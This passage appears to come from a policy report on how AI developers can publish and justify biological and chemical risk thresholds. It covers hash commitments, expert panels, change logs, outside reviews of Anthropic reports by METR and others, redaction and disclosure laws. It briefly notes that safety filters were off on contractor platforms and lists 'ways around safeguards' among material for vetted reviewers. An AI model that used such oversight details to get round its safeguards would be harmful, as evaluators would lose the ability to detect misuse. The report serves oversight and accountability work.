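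A developer that wants to keep its cut-off secret until after the test could publish a cryptographic hash of the document that states it instead. The hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word produces a different code. When the developer later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. The document should include some random characters, because otherwise someone could guess a short text by trying likely cut-offs until the code matched.

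If the threshold depends on expert judgement, reviewers need the panel's make-up and each member's estimates from before and after discussion. With only the average, they can't recalculate the result using the median or tell whether the members agreed or split into groups. The developer can withhold names and still state each member's field, how it recruited them and whether they work for the company. The STREAM reporting standard does not include individual estimates, although it does include how far human graders agreed.

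Each published score needs an uncertainty range. Claude Opus 4 matched the experts on 17 of Deloitte's 33 knowledge questions (52%), with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 68%. That interval accounts for luck with the questions but not for marking errors. The cut-off was 80%, so readers can see that luck with the questions probably didn't decide the verdict.

To judge whether a threshold is too conservative, outsiders most need to know what finding would have led to the opposite decision. Reed and colleagues think it especially important to state what would have led to a higher risk level, which makes sense if the main worry is that a developer will release a dangerous model. If the developer has restricted a model, reviewers need to know what would have cleared it. Opus 4 was not cleared even though its measured uplift of 2.53× was within Anthropic's acceptable range, so reviewers could not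 tell from the published rule what result would have been enough.

The reviewer also needs the developer's estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because the same results can support quite different thresholds depending on that estimate.

### A dated record of changes

Developers have to change cut-offs as tests and models improve. A record of changes should give the date, the old and new cut-offs, the reason, and the scores of recent models at the time. Here is an invented record for the 100-point benchmark, where the developer thinks danger begins at a score of 75.

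| Date | Cut-off | Latest model's score | Reason for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 41 | Allowances of 9 points for measurement error, 9 for elicitation and 7 for progress |
| June | 45 | 44 | "Additional caution" |
| November | 55 | 52 | The test now has 400 questions instead of 100 |

In November, the developer raised the cut-off from 45 to 55 just after a model scored 52, which is above both earlier cut-offs. Critics who fear that the threshold is being loosened will notice the timing. The longer test halves the allowance for measurement error, which justifies raising the original cut-off from 50 to about 55. The other five points only reverse the change made in June. The new cut-off therefore seems reasonable, but the timing gives the developer good reason to publish the model's result under all three cut-offs.

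A critic who fears excess caution will look at the June change, in which the developer lowered the cut-off without naming a new source of error. If the developer had kept no record of this change and stopped there, readers would see only a cut-off of 45 and might assume that someone had calculated it. A few more changes like this could produce a very wide margin that nobody had justified as a whole.

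Because the record's requirements are the same for every change, a developer can't quietly raise a cut-off under commercial pressure or lower it for fear of blame. The record also makes honest changes easier to defend, which would have helped Anthropic when it reworded CB-2.

Developers should also record corrections to past verdicts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic did this in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors could converse with its models to provide feedback. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

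No capability test could have revealed this mistake. Anthropic's February case for known weapons relied more on its safeguards than on its models' limitations, so a reviewer would have needed evidence that the filters were running. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk, and it now believes other similar problems are more likely to exist.

### What outside reviewers managed to check

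In September 2026, a group of outside reviewers examined Anthropic's published evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably did not cross CB-2. They could see that the verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a few people, including just three chemical weapons experts. They could also compare the resources that humans and the model had in one automated test of RNA sequence design. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.

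At Anthropic's prices those tokens would cost about $50, while two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour would cost $300 to $750. The reviewers suspected that the model could have done better with a larger budget, but they could not check because Anthropic had not published scores at different budgets. STREAM's criterion on alternative testing conditions would encourage publishing such scores.

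The reviewers also had no access to unpublished results, so they could judge whether the conclusion was plausible on the published evidence, but not whether that evidence fairly represented all the results. They found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had checked the chemical and biological assessment before release, although Anthropic had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other dangers, such as acting autonomously.

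METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much better access when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement, an internal review of the report and the questions from a staff survey, and exchanged messages with METR's reviewers.

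Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous result would have been consistent with a risk of nearly 50%. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's heading that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, which METR thought might have encouraged reassuring answers.

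METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic had not shown it. METR agreed mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR separately rates whether the information is clear, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. Separate ratings would work well for reviewing a cut-off, because a reviewer might think that a cut-off of 50 is sensible but that the developer's argument for it is poor.

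The arrangement had weaknesses. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it removed nothing and METR was free to tell people that a review was under way. METR wants to limit the veto to redactions in future. The review also took about seven weeks from the first documents to the final text, and Opus 4.6 was already public. A review that late can't prevent a dangerous release, but it could still get needless restrictions lifted.

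METR did not review the chemical and biological sections because it said it lacked the expertise. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers assumed that the model had CB-1 capabilities and assessed only whether it had reached CB-2. Both groups therefore checked findings that a danger was absent. Neither checked the finding behind the biological safeguards that Anthropic has applied since May 2025, so outsiders have given less scrutiny to whether Anthropic is too cautious than to whether it is reckless.

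### Does publication help attackers?

Some details would clearly help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues mention instructions for obtaining weapons, methods for difficult steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Developers also worry about attention hazards, where a report draws people's attention to something they could misuse. Stating that a model is unusually good at one step of making a weapon could do this even without technical information.

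Most of what outsiders need to check whether a threshold is too conservative can be published without helping an attacker. An attacker learns no virology from knowing that the threshold is 22.1%, that 12 experts estimated it, or that the developer changed it in June. The reason for the threshold can be more sensitive, since it may identify the step that is hardest for amateurs. In that case, the developer can publish the allowance for each source of error and share the underlying threat analysis privately.

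Publishing test questions may also let later models learn the answers during training. Their scores would then rise without a matching rise in ability, and the test would produce more false alarms. Reed and colleagues think publishing one example is far less risky than publishing the whole set, and point out that OpenAI has published an example with the dangerous parts removed.

If a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets the developer withhold it without losing marks, provided that an independent party sees it and the developer publishes that party's statement. The value of the statement depends on what the independent party could access. SecureBio promises to disclose which versions of a model it could test and to state publicly if its access was inadequate. It also promises never to accept funding that depends on its results. An independent party should also disclose whether the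 developer could block or edit its statement, as METR did.

Redactions can also hide information that is merely embarrassing. In its August report, Anthropic completely redacted one incident. It had asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review a draft, and the model wrote that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. The suggestion is good, though a developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer. The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without giving its subject. Developers could usually say safely, in one sentence, what kind of information is missing and which conclusion depends on it.

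### Who should see what?

A sensible division would give each group the least sensitive material that lets it do its job.

| Who | What they should see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Capability thresholds, cut-offs and general reasons; scores with their uncertainty; anonymous expert estimates; the finding that would reverse the decision; the record of changes |
| Vetted reviewers | Complete test questions and answers, elicitation methods, detailed threat analysis, ways around safeguards, unpublished results and internal disagreements |
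| Governments only | Intelligence about real groups, and findings that show which route to a weapon a model makes easiest |

The last group should be small, because outsiders can't challenge evidence they haven't seen. It matters most for the number of people who would attempt an attack, one of the weakest inputs in estimates of harm. A government could confirm, without revealing its evidence, that a developer's range for this number is reasonable. For most of the rest, a vetted biologist can judge a cut-off at least as well as an official.

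Vetted reviewers should include both people who think current thresholds are too low and biosecurity specialists who fear they are too high. A vaccine researcher might notice that a test counts routine laboratory advice as dangerous, which a panel of security experts could easily miss.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires some of the public disclosures on this list. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, and must publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact material to protect such things as trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

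A developer could comply with SB 53 without publishing any cut-off. The law does not require the developer to fix the cut-off before testing, name the finding that would reverse its decision, or undergo an independent audit. Readers may also have to consult several documents, because Anthropic's risk reports use "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and the legal definition appears in separate compliance documents.

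The EU's Code of Practice requires more of the developers that sign it. It covers safety margins and the conditions under which a developer's case would no longer hold, and it requires a dated entry explaining how and why a developer changed its framework. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and developers have to publish only summaries, when these are necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Officials may therefore be able to check a threshold that the public can't.

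Illinois's audit law could fill the gap that SB 53 leaves. An audit can reveal excessive caution only if the auditor can compare the results with the cut-off in force at the time and report whether the developer followed it. An auditor who confirms only that the required documents exist would not detect a cut-off that is far too low.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match the pledge. Both commitments are voluntary, so their value depends on the terms. An embedded evaluator could be present when staff choose a cut-off and confirm when they chose it, which a reviewer who arrives after the release can't do. The evaluator would also need the right to publish a finding that the company has been too cautious, and someone inside the company would need to be required to respond. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight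 body, can already demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not asked for one by August.
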